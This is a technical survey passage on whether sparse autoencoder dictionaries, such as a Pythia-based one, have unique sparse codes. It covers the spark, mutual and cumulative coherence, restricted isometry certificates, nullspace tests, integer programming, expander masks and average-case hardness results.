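Suppose every matrix with unique codes had a polynomial-length proof of uniqueness that a program could check quickly. Tillmann and Pfetsch's reduction turns a graph with 10 vertices and 20 edges into a 14-by-20 matrix, which has unique 5-sparse codes exactly when the graph has no clique of size 5. A short proof that the matrix has unique codes would therefore also prove that the graph has no such clique. The same would hold for larger graphs and cliques and, through further reductions, for every problem in coNP. For example, every unsatisfiable logical formula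 would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This would mean that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

Non-uniqueness is easier to prove because one can do so by writing down a dependent set, while no comparable way is known to prove that all the sets are independent. This asymmetry does not extend to algorithms, since a program that decides whether the spark is at most 2k also decides whether it exceeds 2k, with the answers swapped. For this reason Tillmann and Pfetsch use the single term "NP-hard" for both versions of a question.

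If NP and coNP differ, then for every proof format, some matrices have unique codes but no short proof of uniqueness. Like the hardness theorems, this doesn't identify any particular matrix, and a trained decoder need not be one of them.

Interactive proofs offer a way around this in principle. The checker puts random questions to a prover with unlimited computing power and tests whether the answers are consistent, instead of reading a fixed proof. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, such a prover can convince a fast checker of any true statement in PSPACE, a class that contains all of coNP. The checker can make the chance of accepting a false statement arbitrarily small. But in the standard protocol, the prover has to sum a polynomial over every candidate set to show that none of them is dependent. The Pythia dictionary has far too many candidate sets for anyone to compute this sum.

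### One dictionary, two equally good encoders

Nelson and colleagues build an explicit witness to prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can still have unstable codes. Their dictionary starts with k perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, eₖ. Two further columns lie in the plane of the last two:

aₖ₊₁ = (eₖ₋₁ + κeₖ)/√(1 + κ²) and aₖ₊₂ = (κeₖ₋₁ + eₖ)/√(1 + κ²),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. All remaining columns can be any unit vectors in the space that e₁, …, eₖ span.

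Let S be the support consisting of the first k columns, and let S′ be S with its last two columns replaced by aₖ₊₁ and aₖ₊₂. Since κ is not 1, the two new columns are not parallel, so they span the same plane as eₖ₋₁ and eₖ. Therefore S and S′ span the same k-dimensional space, and every vector in that space has one code on S and another on S′. For example, with κ = 1/2, the vector eₖ₋₁ + eₖ has strength 1 on each of its two features in S and strength √5/3, or about 0.75, on each of its two features in S′.

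Two codes for a vector also give two encoders for an SAE. If an encoder f produces k-sparse codes for this dictionary, its reconstruction of an activation x is Df(x), which lies in the k-dimensional space because all the columns do. A second encoder could compute this reconstruction and then output its code on S, and a third could output its code on S′. All three encoders give the same reconstruction and error on every input. But if the reconstruction has any component in the plane of eₖ₋₁ and eₖ, its codes on S and S′ have different supports, so at least one of the new encoders disagrees with f on that input. Neither more training data nor a lower error would help to choose between them. Nelson and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, which guarantees at least one such input but does not cover probabilities.

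The construction is very different from a trained SAE. With k = 40, all 4096 columns would lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, so the SAE could only reconstruct activations close to that small subspace. The theorem also allows negative strengths, which a standard SAE does not. If κ = 1/2 and a vector has positive coordinates along eₖ₋₁ and eₖ, its code on S′ includes a negative strength whenever one coordinate is more than twice the other. For a standard SAE, the ambiguity would therefore cover only part of the space. The dictionary is also easy to detect, because the three columns eₖ₋₁, eₖ and aₖ₊₁ are already linearly dependent.

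Other ambiguities may be much harder to detect, depending on how many features they involve. If two codes for the same activation differ in strength on t features, their difference is a witness with t nonzero entries. Two codes that agree on most features therefore produce a small dependent set, but if they share no features, there may be no dependent set smaller than 80.

### Searching for dependent columns

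Small sets can be searched completely. Two unit-length columns are dependent only if their cosine is 1 or −1, so the 8.4 million cosines that give the mutual coherence also show whether the spark exceeds 2. For three columns with pairwise cosines p, q and r, the test is whether

1 + 2pqr − p² − q² − r²

equals zero. This expression is the squared volume of the box that the three columns span, and a dependent triple spans a flat one. The Pythia dictionary has 1.1 × 10¹⁰ triples, and each takes only a handful of multiplications once the cosines are in memory, so a laptop could finish in minutes. Results very close to zero would need a second look in exact arithmetic.

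If no triple is dependent, the spark exceeds 3, and any two codes for the same activation must differ in strength on at least four features. This proves a modest fact about the trained dictionary, but code uniqueness at k = 40 requires raising the bound to 81 features, because two codes with 40 features each can differ on at most 80. A single dependent pair or triple would be enough to refute uniqueness at k = 40 for codes whose strengths can be positive or negative.

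Meet-in-the-middle search goes somewhat further by splitting the set in half. To look for eight dependent columns, it lists weighted sums of four columns, sorts the list and looks for two sums that are equal. Their difference is a combination of at most eight columns that equals zero. If the weights can only be 1 or −1, the list has about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries, compared with 2 × 10²⁴ sets of eight columns. But the search needs a great deal of memory, and it misses any dependency that uses other weights. At 80 columns the method is infeasible, because there are 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 columns for one half.

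For large sets, the practical methods give up on completeness. Tillmann and Pfetsch describe a reduction that makes any solver for sparse recovery into a search for dependent columns. It takes the columns one at a time, fixes the strength of the current column at 1, and asks for the fewest other columns that cancel it. The smallest set found over all 4096 starting columns would give the spark if the solver always found the best answer. No efficient solver does so on every input unless P = NP, but researchers can plug in one of two standard heuristics:

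- *Orthogonal matching pursuit* is a greedy method. It picks the column best aligned with the part of the target that it has not yet explained, refits all the strengths, and repeats. For the Pythia dictionary, it would stop after 79 columns.
- *ℓ1 minimisation* considers every combination that cancels the current column and chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, and its solutions tend to have few nonzero strengths.

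Any dependency that either method finds is a valid witness, which a multiplication can confirm. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a search can miss a dependency that exists. Suppose we place the three-column dictionary e₁, e₂ and c = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 in three dimensions and add v = (1, 1, 1)/√3 as a fourth column. The first three columns are still dependent. A greedy search that starts from c and may use two other columns picks v first, because the cosine of c with v is 0.82, compared with 0.71 for e₁ and e₂. Neither e₁ nor e₂ alone completes a dependency with c and v, so the search fails. Had it started from e₁, it would have picked c, then e₂, and found the dependency.

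Trying every starting column finds the witness in this example, but it won't work for every dictionary. Unless P = NP, every fast search misses the witness in some dictionary that has one. Trained dictionaries may also be harder for greedy search than random ones. When Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit as a reference method for computing codes, its codes were at least as repeatable across seeds as those of the SAE encoders on synthetic data, but less repeatable on Pythia activations.

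A failed ℓ1 search would amount to a proof under certain conditions. Weed cites a theorem of Candès that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector exactly if the matrix has the RIP of order 2k with δ below √2 − 1. In the search above, if the other 4095 columns had the RIP of order 158 with such a δ, the method would be certain to find any combination of 79 or fewer of them that cancels the current column. But that condition already implies that 40-sparse codes over those 4095 columns are unique, so one would have to prove nearly the whole result before the search could contribute to it. An easier option is to plant a dependency in a copy of the dictionary and see whether the search finds it. If it does, a failed search on the original would be somewhat stronger evidence that no dependency exists, although one that arose in training could be harder to find than a planted one.

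### Near-witnesses

An exact dependency among 80 trained columns would be unlikely, and rounding the weights to 32 bits would usually break it. In practice, the greater danger is a sparse vector that the dictionary maps almost to zero. For example, two columns with a cosine of 0.99 are linearly independent, so they do not lower the spark. But if an activation lies exactly along one of them, the other reconstructs it to within a distance of 0.14, well below the Pythia SAE's typical error of about 0.41, so an encoder could pick either.

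A *near-witness* at tolerance τ is a nonzero vector h with at most 2k nonzero entries and

‖Dh‖ ≤ τ‖h‖.

An exact witness has τ = 0, and the pair with cosine 0.99 gives τ = 0.1. If a dictionary has no near-witness at tolerance τ, it satisfies the lower half of the RIP of order 2k with δ = 1 − τ². Checking a near-witness takes one multiplication, as before, and a comparison of two lengths.

τ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the test misses ambiguities that affect real codes, and if it is too large, even an ideal dictionary fails. Suppose an activation is the sum of 41 perpendicular features, and the two weakest each have strength 0.4. An SAE with k = 40 has to drop one feature, and dropping either of these two leaves an error of 0.4. The two resulting codes are equally good because of the limit on k, not because of a fault in the dictionary. The corresponding h has τ = 1, and any tolerance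 that counts it as a near-witness would fail every dictionary.

The tolerance τ can be set from Δ, the smallest difference between codes that matters. Two codes with error at most ε have reconstructions at most 2ε apart, so showing that the dictionary has no near-witness at τ = 2ε/Δ is enough to exclude such pairs at least Δ apart. For the Pythia SAE, with ε = 0.41 and Δ = 1, τ is about 0.81, which requires δ to be no more than about 0.34. If the error were 0.05, τ would be 0.1, and δ could be as large as 0.99. With a more accurate SAE, the same conclusion about the codes therefore holds even if the dictionary is much less well-behaved.

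Theorists can avoid choosing a tolerance. The hardness proof in *Full Spark Frames* (2011) uses integer matrices, for which dependence is exact and no truncation is necessary. Weed's theorem on approximate certification shows that the problem is still hard when a tolerance is allowed. The asymmetry also remains. In his reduction from a logic puzzle, the near-witness encodes a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check quickly, but there is no comparably short proof known in general that a matrix has the RIP. Weed also proves that, for some constant factor, it is NP-hard to estimate the smallest valid δ at a given order to within that factor. A fast search for the worst near-witness is therefore not guaranteed to come arbitrarily close.

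Tillmann and Pfetsch left open whether RIP certification for a given δ between 0 and 1 belongs to coNP, meaning that every matrix without the property has a short refutation. No later paper appears to have settled the question, but a short argument indicates that the answer is yes. The refutation can be the list of columns on which the RIP fails. This avoids having to write out a sparse vector whose length the matrix changes too much, which is difficult because the most obvious such vector, an eigenvector, may have irrational entries. The checker computes the table G of inner products between the listed columns, which has 80 rows for the Pythia dictionary. The RIP holds on these columns exactly when neither G − (1 − δ)I nor (1 + δ)I − G has a negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. If δ and the entries of D are fractions, a symmetric form of Gaussian elimination decides this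 exactly without computing any eigenvalues, and the fractions stay short enough for the check to run in polynomial time. Together with the known hardness result, this would make RIP certification coNP-complete, so short proofs for all matrices with the RIP would also require NP = coNP.

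## Which uniqueness certificates can be computed, and how far do they reach?

A certificate only has to work for the dictionary being checked, even if some matrices have no short proof of uniqueness. The usual test computes a simple quantity that, if small enough, guarantees that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent. If the quantity is too large, the test is inconclusive. Such tests never certify a dictionary wrongly, so they differ in the largest k they can certify, which must be at least 40 for the Pythia dictionary.

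### The coherence certificate

The cheapest certificate uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. Suppose p columns are linearly dependent, so that some nonzero h with entries only on those columns satisfies Dh = 0. Let hᵢ be the entry of h with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of Dh = 0 with column aᵢ gives

hᵢ = −Σ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩hⱼ, where j runs over the other p − 1 columns.

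Each term on the right is at most μ|hᵢ| in absolute value, so |hᵢ| ≤ (p − 1)μ|hᵢ|. Dividing by |hᵢ| gives p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Since this holds for every dependent set,

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ(D).

The argument is a special case of Gershgorin's theorem, which says that every eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For the matrix of inner products between p columns, this means every eigenvalue lies within (p − 1)μ of 1. Dependent columns would produce an eigenvalue of 0, which is impossible when (p − 1)μ is less than 1.

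Codes are therefore unique whenever μ(2k − 1) < 1. For the three-column dictionary in the plane, μ is 0.71, so the certificate gives a spark of at least 2.41. The spark is a whole number, so it must be at least 3, which is its true value.

### A floor under the coherence

An overcomplete dictionary cannot make all its cosines arbitrarily small. The table of all m² inner products has trace m and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so the squares of its eigenvalues sum to at least m²/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging gives the Welch bound:

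μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

For d = 768 and m = 4096, the Welch bound limits coherence to no less than about 0.0325. Even for a dictionary that reached this minimum, coherence would prove only that the spark is at least 32, which guarantees unique codes up to k = 15. Certifying k = 40 requires a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.0127. In 768 dimensions, the Welch bound allows that only for dictionaries with at most 875 columns. Almost every 768-by-4096 matrix has unique codes up to k = 384, so the certificate misses most of the range in which uniqueness holds.

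The largest cosine between columns in real dictionaries is also well above the lower bound. If the columns were independent random directions, a typical cosine would be about 0.036, but the largest of the 8.4 million pairwise cosines would be about 0.19.

| Mutual coherence | Proven spark | Certified k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.19 (typical of random columns) | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5 |
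| 0.0325 (Welch floor) | 32 | 15 |
| 0.0126 (impossible at this shape) | 81 | 40 |

A trained dictionary with a pair of nearly opposite columns has a coherence near 1, so it belongs in the first row, where the certificate proves only that no two columns are parallel. Penalizing overlap between columns during training should lower the coherence, but it cannot lower it below the Welch bound.

Reconstruction error lowers the largest k that coherence can certify. Gershgorin's theorem also shows that the dictionary has the RIP of order 2k with δ = (2k − 1)μ, whenever that number is below 1. At the Pythia SAE's typical error, ruling out two equally good codes at distance 1 from each other requires δ to be at most about 0.34. Even with the smallest possible coherence, (2k − 1)μ stays within that limit only up to k = 5.

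### Cumulative coherence

A single pair of nearly parallel columns makes the mutual coherence large, even if all other pairs are nearly perpendicular. Cumulative coherence, also known as the Babel function, is less sensitive to a single pair. It sums each column's p largest absolute cosines with other columns, and μ₁(p) is the largest of these sums. Gershgorin's theorem uses row sums, so the same argument shows that k-sparse codes are unique if μ₁(2k − 1) < 1.

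Suppose one pair of columns has a cosine of 0.5 and all other cosines are at most 0.05. Mutual coherence certifies only k = 1. The cumulative version certifies up to k = 5, because it adds one cosine of 0.5 to 2k − 2 cosines of at most 0.05, and the total stays below 1 up to that point. It needs the same 8.4 million inner products, plus some sorting.

Uneven dictionaries do gain from this test, but the limit for any 768-by-4096 dictionary is still k = 15. By the Welch argument, at least one column has squared cosines with the other 4095 that sum to at least 4.33. The sum of that column's 31 largest cosines is smallest when all 4095 are equal, at about 0.0325 each. Even then the sum is 1.008, which is too large to pass the test at k = 16.

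### Linear and semidefinite tests

Stronger tests use the dictionary's nullspace, the set of all vectors it maps to zero, to check whether ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. If it does, k-sparse codes are unique, because two such codes for one activation cannot each have a smaller sum of absolute strengths than the other.

ℓ1 minimisation succeeds on every k-sparse code exactly when the dictionary has a form of the *nullspace property*: in every nonzero vector h with Dh = 0, the k largest entries account for less than half of the sum of absolute values. For the three-column dictionary, every such h is a multiple of (1, 1, −√2). Its largest entry accounts for 41% of the sum and its two largest for 71%, so the property holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

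Finding the worst h is intractable in general, but an upper bound on the share held by its k largest entries is enough. Iouditski and Nemirovski (2008), in *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization*, compute such a bound with linear programming. Take any matrix Y with the same shape as D. If Dh = 0, then h = (I − YᵀD)h, so h is a weighted combination of the columns of I − YᵀD. If the absolute entries of h sum to 1, the k largest cannot add up to more than the largest sum of k absolute entries in any column of I − YᵀD. Linear programming then finds the Y that minimizes this bound, and a bound below 1/2 certifies the dictionary. Y is then a short proof of uniqueness that anyone can check with one matrix multiplication and some sorting.

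Setting Y = D/(1 + μ) reproduces the coherence certificate, so the optimised test is never weaker than coherence. In experiments it was often much stronger. The table gives Iouditski and Nemirovski's results for random Gaussian matrices with 1024 columns, the largest they tested, next to the largest k for which codes are unique with probability 1.

| Dimensions | Certified by coherence | Certified by linear test | ℓ1 recovery fails beyond | Codes unique up to |
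|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 102 |
| 512 | 3 | 10 | 61 | 256 |
| 716 | 3 | 15 | 105 | 358 |
| 921 | 4 | 32 | 161 | 460 |

The first row is closest in shape to the Pythia dictionary, with five columns per dimension. In that row, the linear test reaches 4, compared with 2 for coherence. Tests of ℓ1 recovery also lose reach because ℓ1 recovery is a stronger property than uniqueness. The search for bad nullspace vectors, reported in the fourth column, shows that even a perfect test of ℓ1 recovery would have to stop at 18, although codes remain unique up to 102.

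Structured matrices can behave differently. For a matrix that blurs a 32-by-32 grid, coherence certified nothing, while the linear test certified k = 5. The search showed that ℓ1 recovery fails beyond k = 7, so the linear test came within two of the largest k at which recovery works. Trained decoders are also structured, but in a different way.

These results used a version of the test that needs less computation and splits into one small linear program per column. The 204-by-1024 matrix took about 20 minutes on one processor core. The Pythia dictionary would need 4096 programs with 769 unknowns each, which is easily feasible. The full version is a single linear program, and by Iouditski and Nemirovski's formula it would have about 34 million constraints and 20 million unknowns for the Pythia dictionary.

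d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2008), in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, bound the same share in another way. They write the problem in terms of products of pairs of unknowns, arrange the products in a matrix that must have rank one, and then drop the rank requirement. What remains is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently in principle. On 600 small matrices with 40 columns each, the semidefinite bound was lower than the linear one in 563 cases, but never by more than 0.04. Their code could handle matrices with 500 columns, slowly. Its worst-case running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of columns, so 4096 columns would take about 4,500 times as long as 500.

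Both tests are stricter than necessary for standard SAEs, whose codes are positive. *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions* (Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski, 2009) gives similar computable conditions for codes in which some or all signs are known in advance. These conditions would suit SAEs better, and a dictionary would not fail them merely because it contains a column and its negative.

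### The square-root limit

The linear and semidefinite tests both have a limit that more computing power cannot remove. Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that the linear test never certifies a k of 2√(2d) or more when the dictionary has at least 32 columns per dimension. This limit is about 78 for d = 768, but the Pythia dictionary has too few columns for the theorem to apply. d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui's result is more relevant here because it covers any dictionary with at least twice as many columns as dimensions. Their semidefinite test fails once k reaches √(2d), which is about 39.2 for d = 768, so it cannot certify k = 40.

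Repeating their construction with the exact dimensions of the Pythia dictionary gives a much lower limit. Ideally, the semidefinite test would cover only rank-one matrices Z, each built from a single nullspace vector. Without the rank requirement, it also covers the projection Q onto the whole nullspace, which has at least 4096 − 768 = 3328 dimensions. If it has exactly 3328, the diagonal of Q sums to 3328, and the absolute values of all its entries sum to at most about 105,600. The basic version of the test maximizes the diagonal sum of Z while keeping the sum of the absolute values of all entries to at most k. Scaling Q to meet this constraint gives a diagonal sum of at least 3328k/105,600, or 0.0315k, which exceeds 1/2 at k = 16.

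No 768-by-4096 dictionary can therefore pass at k = 16. Adding d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui's tighter constraints does not change this, and a similar calculation gives the same limit for the linear test. Coherence, cumulative coherence and both relaxations can certify uniqueness only up to k = 15 for a dictionary of this shape. The more elaborate tests get closer to this limit on ordinary matrices.

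Iouditski and Nemirovski show that if a matrix has the RIP of order s with a moderate δ, their test certifies it for k up to roughly √s. They did not know whether another efficient test could do better. Later work on random matrices addresses that question.

### Computing the spark exactly

Integer programming avoids the ceiling because it does not have to finish in polynomial time. Tillmann's 2019 solver gives each column a binary variable marking whether it belongs to the dependent set, and minimises the size of that set subject to Dh = 0. To exclude h = 0, it requires one entry of h to equal 1 and all others to lie between −1 and 1. Any nonzero h can be rescaled to meet this condition. The solver then uses branch and cut, which fixes some variables, computes a lower bound on the size of any dependent set consistent with those choices, and discards the branch if the bound is at least the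 size of the smallest set found so far.

According to Computational Optimization and Applications' *COAP 2019 Best Paper Prize*, Tillmann tested the solver on 100 matrices, some with well over 1,000 columns. It found the exact spark of 82 of them within an hour each, compared with 66 for the commercial solver Cplex and 58 for Gurobi. On the 18 matrices that no solver finished, the smallest dependent set Tillmann's solver found was on average about three times as large as the lower bound it had proven.

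For the Pythia dictionary, which has 4096 columns, proving that the spark is at least 81 would be enough to guarantee code uniqueness, so the solver could stop before finding the exact spark. Any 769 columns are dependent, so the spark is at most 769. Even if the solver never found a smaller dependent set, it could stop with a gap of about 850% between its lower and upper bounds.

The solver's lower bound would start far below 81. Once the solver has chosen which entry of h equals 1, the simplest lower bound comes from letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This turns the problem into ℓ1 minimisation, which is the linear test for k = 1 in another form. For a 768-by-4096 dictionary, the weakest of these bounds is at most 31.7, so it proves a spark of 32 at best. Branching and additional constraints, called cuts, would have to raise the bound further. One family of cuts in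 Tillmann's solver requires a dependent set to include at least one column outside any given basis (a set of 768 independent columns). If every set of 768 columns is a basis, giving each column a fractional value of 1/3328 satisfies all these cuts, with a total of only 1.23. Combining cuts with branching may do better in practice, but the number of branches could be enormous.

The hardness theorems do not rule out computing a uniqueness certificate for a particular trained decoder. The programs that compute these certificates normally use floating-point arithmetic, so a strict proof would also require rechecking the bounds in exact arithmetic.

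### Building the certificate into the dictionary

One can also try to train a dictionary that is easy to certify, rather than test a finished one. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) fixes in advance which decoder entries may be nonzero. This pattern, called the mask, gives each column r random positions out of d, and training adjusts only the values at those positions. If the columns in a small set rarely share positions, their sum cannot easily cancel to zero.

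The uniqueness theorem has two ingredients. *Expansion* says that every set of at most 2k columns covers at least (1 − ε) times as many positions as it would without any overlap. *Flatness* is measured by β, which is √r times the largest absolute entry in the decoder. It equals 1 if all nonzero entries are the same size, and can be as large as √r if one entry dominates its column. Mendoza-Smith proves that k-sparse codes are unique if

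2β²ε < 1.

The proof compares the total size of the columns' entries with the amount that overlaps can cancel. The absolute entries of a unit-length column sum to at least √r/β, so a sparse combination with strengths u has a total of at least (√r/β)‖u‖₁ before any cancellation, where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. Overlaps can remove at most 2βε√r‖u‖₁. If the condition holds, this is less than the total, so the combination cannot be zero. The condition requires ε to be below 1/2 for perfectly flat columns, and below 1/8 if the largest entry is twice the flat value.

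This kind of certificate can exceed the square-root limit. For large random masks, the expansion condition holds with high probability for k proportional to the dimension, provided that r is large enough and k/d is small enough. Training must also keep the columns flat. But certifying the expansion of a given mask is itself NP-hard, so the design moves the hard problem from certifying the decoder to certifying the mask.

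Mendoza-Smith therefore estimated ε by searching for sets of columns with many overlaps, using a thousand random sets, 30 runs of a greedy method that maximised overlaps, and the closest neighbours of every column. The models had 4096 features and were trained on 512-dimensional activations from Pythia-70M. For every trained combination of r and k, 2β²ε was well above 1, so the theorem certified none of the models.

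That negative result is reliable, because one set with too many overlaps is enough to disprove expansion. A value below 1 would not have proved expansion, since the search could have missed a worse set.

Simple counting explains most of the failures. If ε is below 1/2, the 2k columns must cover more than kr positions, but there are only 512. The main experiments used r = 7, 50 and 200 with k = 16, 32, 64 and 128. In all but three of these twelve combinations (r = 7 with k = 16, 32 or 64), kr exceeds 512, so no mask could satisfy the condition. By the same count, each column of the Pythia-160M dictionary could have at most 19 nonzero entries out of 768 at k = 40.

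A second theorem in the same work guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy method for computing codes, finds the right support if β²ε(2k + 1) < 1 and expansion holds for sets of up to k + 1 columns. With 4096 columns on 512 positions, at least two columns must share a position, so ε is at least 1/(2r). The condition therefore requires r to be greater than k. Expansion also requires (k + 1)r to be close to 512 or below, because there are only 512 positions. Both requirements can be met only for k up to about 22, near the square root of 512.

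Mendoza-Smith calls the certificates loose because the encoder and the greedy method reconstruct activations successfully on the same models. But good reconstruction is only weak evidence that codes are unique. The overlaps within the supports that the SAE used are more direct evidence. At r = 7 and k = 64, a median of 36% of the positions were lost to overlap in these supports, compared with at least 43% for any set of 128 columns. aRIP is also based on testing only supports that occur in the data.

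Sparse columns also reduce accuracy. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 6144 features and k = 64, a standard SAE had a relative reconstruction error of 0.33. With 300 nonzero entries per column the error was 0.40, and with 10 it was 0.52. Mendoza-Smith also measured how much of the language model's performance is retained when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where 0 means no better than deleting the activation and 1 means no loss. The standard SAE scored 0.95, compared with 0.89 with 300 entries and 0.77 with 10.

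Very sparse columns also seem to be harder to interpret. Two language models, blind to which SAE each feature came from, rated the coherence of features from three Pythia-70M SAEs on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 for the standard SAE, 3.7 for r = 200 and 2.8 for r = 7. With only 25 features per SAE, the difference between 3.6 and 3.7 means little. The drop at r = 7 is clearer, and r = 7 is the only one of the three settings where counting does not rule out the uniqueness certificate at the values of k used in the experiments.

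## Is certification easier for typical or slightly perturbed dictionaries?

The matrices in the worst-case proofs encode cliques and logic puzzles, so typical dictionaries might be easier to certify. But even if a randomly drawn dictionary almost certainly has the desired property, an algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" may be unable to confirm it for the dictionary at hand. For example, in a 768-by-4096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, 40-sparse codes are unique with probability 1, but the coherence certificate typically proves uniqueness only up to sparsity k = 3.

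### How well-behaved is a random dictionary?

Exact uniqueness still allows near-ties, so theorists usually study the restricted isometry property (RIP). Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) recall in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* that a d-by-m matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d has the RIP of order s with high probability if s is at most a constant times δ²d/log m. The known efficient certificates work only for s up to about the square root of d.

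For the Pythia dictionary, √d is about 28 and d/ln m is about 92. The relevant RIP order for code uniqueness is 2k = 80, which is between these values. This dictionary therefore appears to lie in the gap where a random dictionary has the RIP but no fast method can confirm it.

At this size, however, the constants matter. The version of the theorem that Ding and colleagues quote bounds the probability of failure by

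2 exp(s ln(9em/s) − δ²d/256).

When d = 768, the first term exceeds 11 for every s and the subtracted term is at most 3, so the bound is larger than 1 and uninformative.

A direct estimate shows that a random dictionary of this shape doesn't have the RIP of order 80 at all. Take one column and the 79 others most closely aligned with it, flipping signs so that all their cosines with it are positive. The squares of these cosines add up to about c² = 0.75. Now give the first column weight α and divide a weight β among the others in proportion to their cosines, with α² + β² = 1. The squared length of the combination is about

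(α + cβ)² + β²,

because the parts of the other columns perpendicular to the first are nearly perpendicular to each other. As α and β vary, this expression ranges from about 0.43 to 2.3. The RIP allows nothing above 1 + δ, which is less than 2.

The lower end of the range matters more for uniqueness. A squared length of 0.43 makes the combination a near-witness with τ = 0.66. At the Pythia SAE's typical error, ruling out equally good codes at distance 1 from each other would require a dictionary with no near-witness at τ = 0.81. A random dictionary fails that test, so failing it would not make a trained dictionary unusual. In practice, the SAE's reconstruction error is too large for a dictionary to pass the test.

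### Certifiers and planted subgraphs

Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, define a certifier as a test that never answers "yes" for a matrix without the RIP and, as the matrices grow, answers "no" for at most a third of random ones. Any other fixed fraction below 1 would also work. A fast certifier could also be used to produce matrices with a guaranteed RIP, by drawing random matrices until it answered "yes".

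Coherence gives a fast certifier when d is at least a constant times s² log m/δ². A random matrix has the RIP when d is of order s log m/δ², which is smaller by a factor of s. Assuming that a certain problem about random graphs is hard, Wang, Berthet and Plan prove that no polynomial-time certifier works throughout this gap. This holds even for the part of the gap where d exceeds s^(1+α) log m/δ², for any fixed α < 1.

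In that problem, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair of vertices in a graph shares an edge. The graph may also contain a planted subgraph, a small group of vertices with noticeably more than half of the possible edges between them. The assumption is that no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the planted subgraph when it has at most n^(1/2 − δ) of the graph's n vertices, for some fixed δ > 0. If the planted subgraph has every possible edge, this becomes the planted clique problem. The assumption is weaker than the usual planted clique conjecture, because it would still hold if an algorithm found planted cliques by exploiting special features of cliques.

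The reduction turns the graph into a matrix by picking two random groups of vertices, one for the rows and one for the columns. If a row vertex and a column vertex share an edge, the matrix entry is drawn from the positive half of the bell curve, and otherwise from the negative half. If the graph has no planted dense subgraph, the entries are independent Gaussian numbers, and a certifier should usually answer "yes". If it has one, the columns for the subgraph's vertices tend to have positive entries in the same rows. Adding these columns with equal weights then gives a vector longer than the RIP allows, so the certifier has to answer "no". A fast certifier would therefore detect planted dense subgraphs.

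This result has limited relevance to feature dictionaries because it concerns a forbidden vector that is too long, whereas uniqueness fails when a vector is too short. The excess length also shrinks as the matrices grow, so the theorem covers only values of δ that tend to zero. Weed, who proved the worst-case result for approximate certification, left open whether the technique extends to the approximate version.

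The graph assumption has held up so far. In a random graph with a million vertices, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 33 vertices, so exhaustive search could detect a planted clique somewhat larger than that. But Kunisky and Mao (2026) report in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that no known polynomial-time algorithm works for cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices, which here is 1000. Their own method improves only the constant factor, lowering the size that an almost linear-time algorithm can find from about 607 to 332 if matrix multiplication is as fast as many researchers believe.

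### A hidden sparse vector

Ding and colleagues study the half of the RIP that matters for uniqueness, and their result holds for any fixed δ between 0 and 1. They compare a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with one that contains a hidden near-witness. To make the second matrix, they choose a random sparse vector x whose nonzero entries have equal size and random signs, then remove most of each row's component along x, so that multiplying the matrix by x gives an unusually short vector. With s = 80, x has about 40 nonzero entries, so only about 40 of the 4096 columns change.

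A certifier has to answer "yes" for most matrices of the first kind and "no" for almost all of the second kind, which lack the RIP. Its answers would therefore reveal whether a matrix contains a hidden vector, even if the certifier doesn't search for one. If no fast algorithm can tell the two kinds apart, there is no fast certifier. Anyone examining an SAE decoder that looks random faces the same obstacle, because a decoder with a hidden near-witness could look the same.

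No known technique can prove that telling the two kinds apart is hard, even assuming P ≠ NP. Ding and colleagues instead prove that a large family of tests, called low-degree tests, fails. A low-degree test computes a polynomial in the matrix entries, which is a sum of products of at most D entries each, where D is the degree, and compares the result with a threshold. Many standard algorithms, including those based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, behave like polynomials of degree about log m. They show that no polynomial of degree much below s²/d separates the two kinds of matrix. This suggests that telling them apart takes time m raised to the power s²/d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so doubling the sparsity s would quadruple the exponent.

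An older algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves roughly this running time. It examines every set of r columns, where r is smaller than s, and finds the smallest δ for which the RIP holds at order r. It then multiplies this δ by (s − 1)/(r − 1) and certifies the matrix if the result is no larger than the permitted value. With r = 2 this is the coherence certificate, and with r = s it would be exhaustive search. On large random matrices, it works with r of order s²/(δ²d), again up to logarithmic factors.

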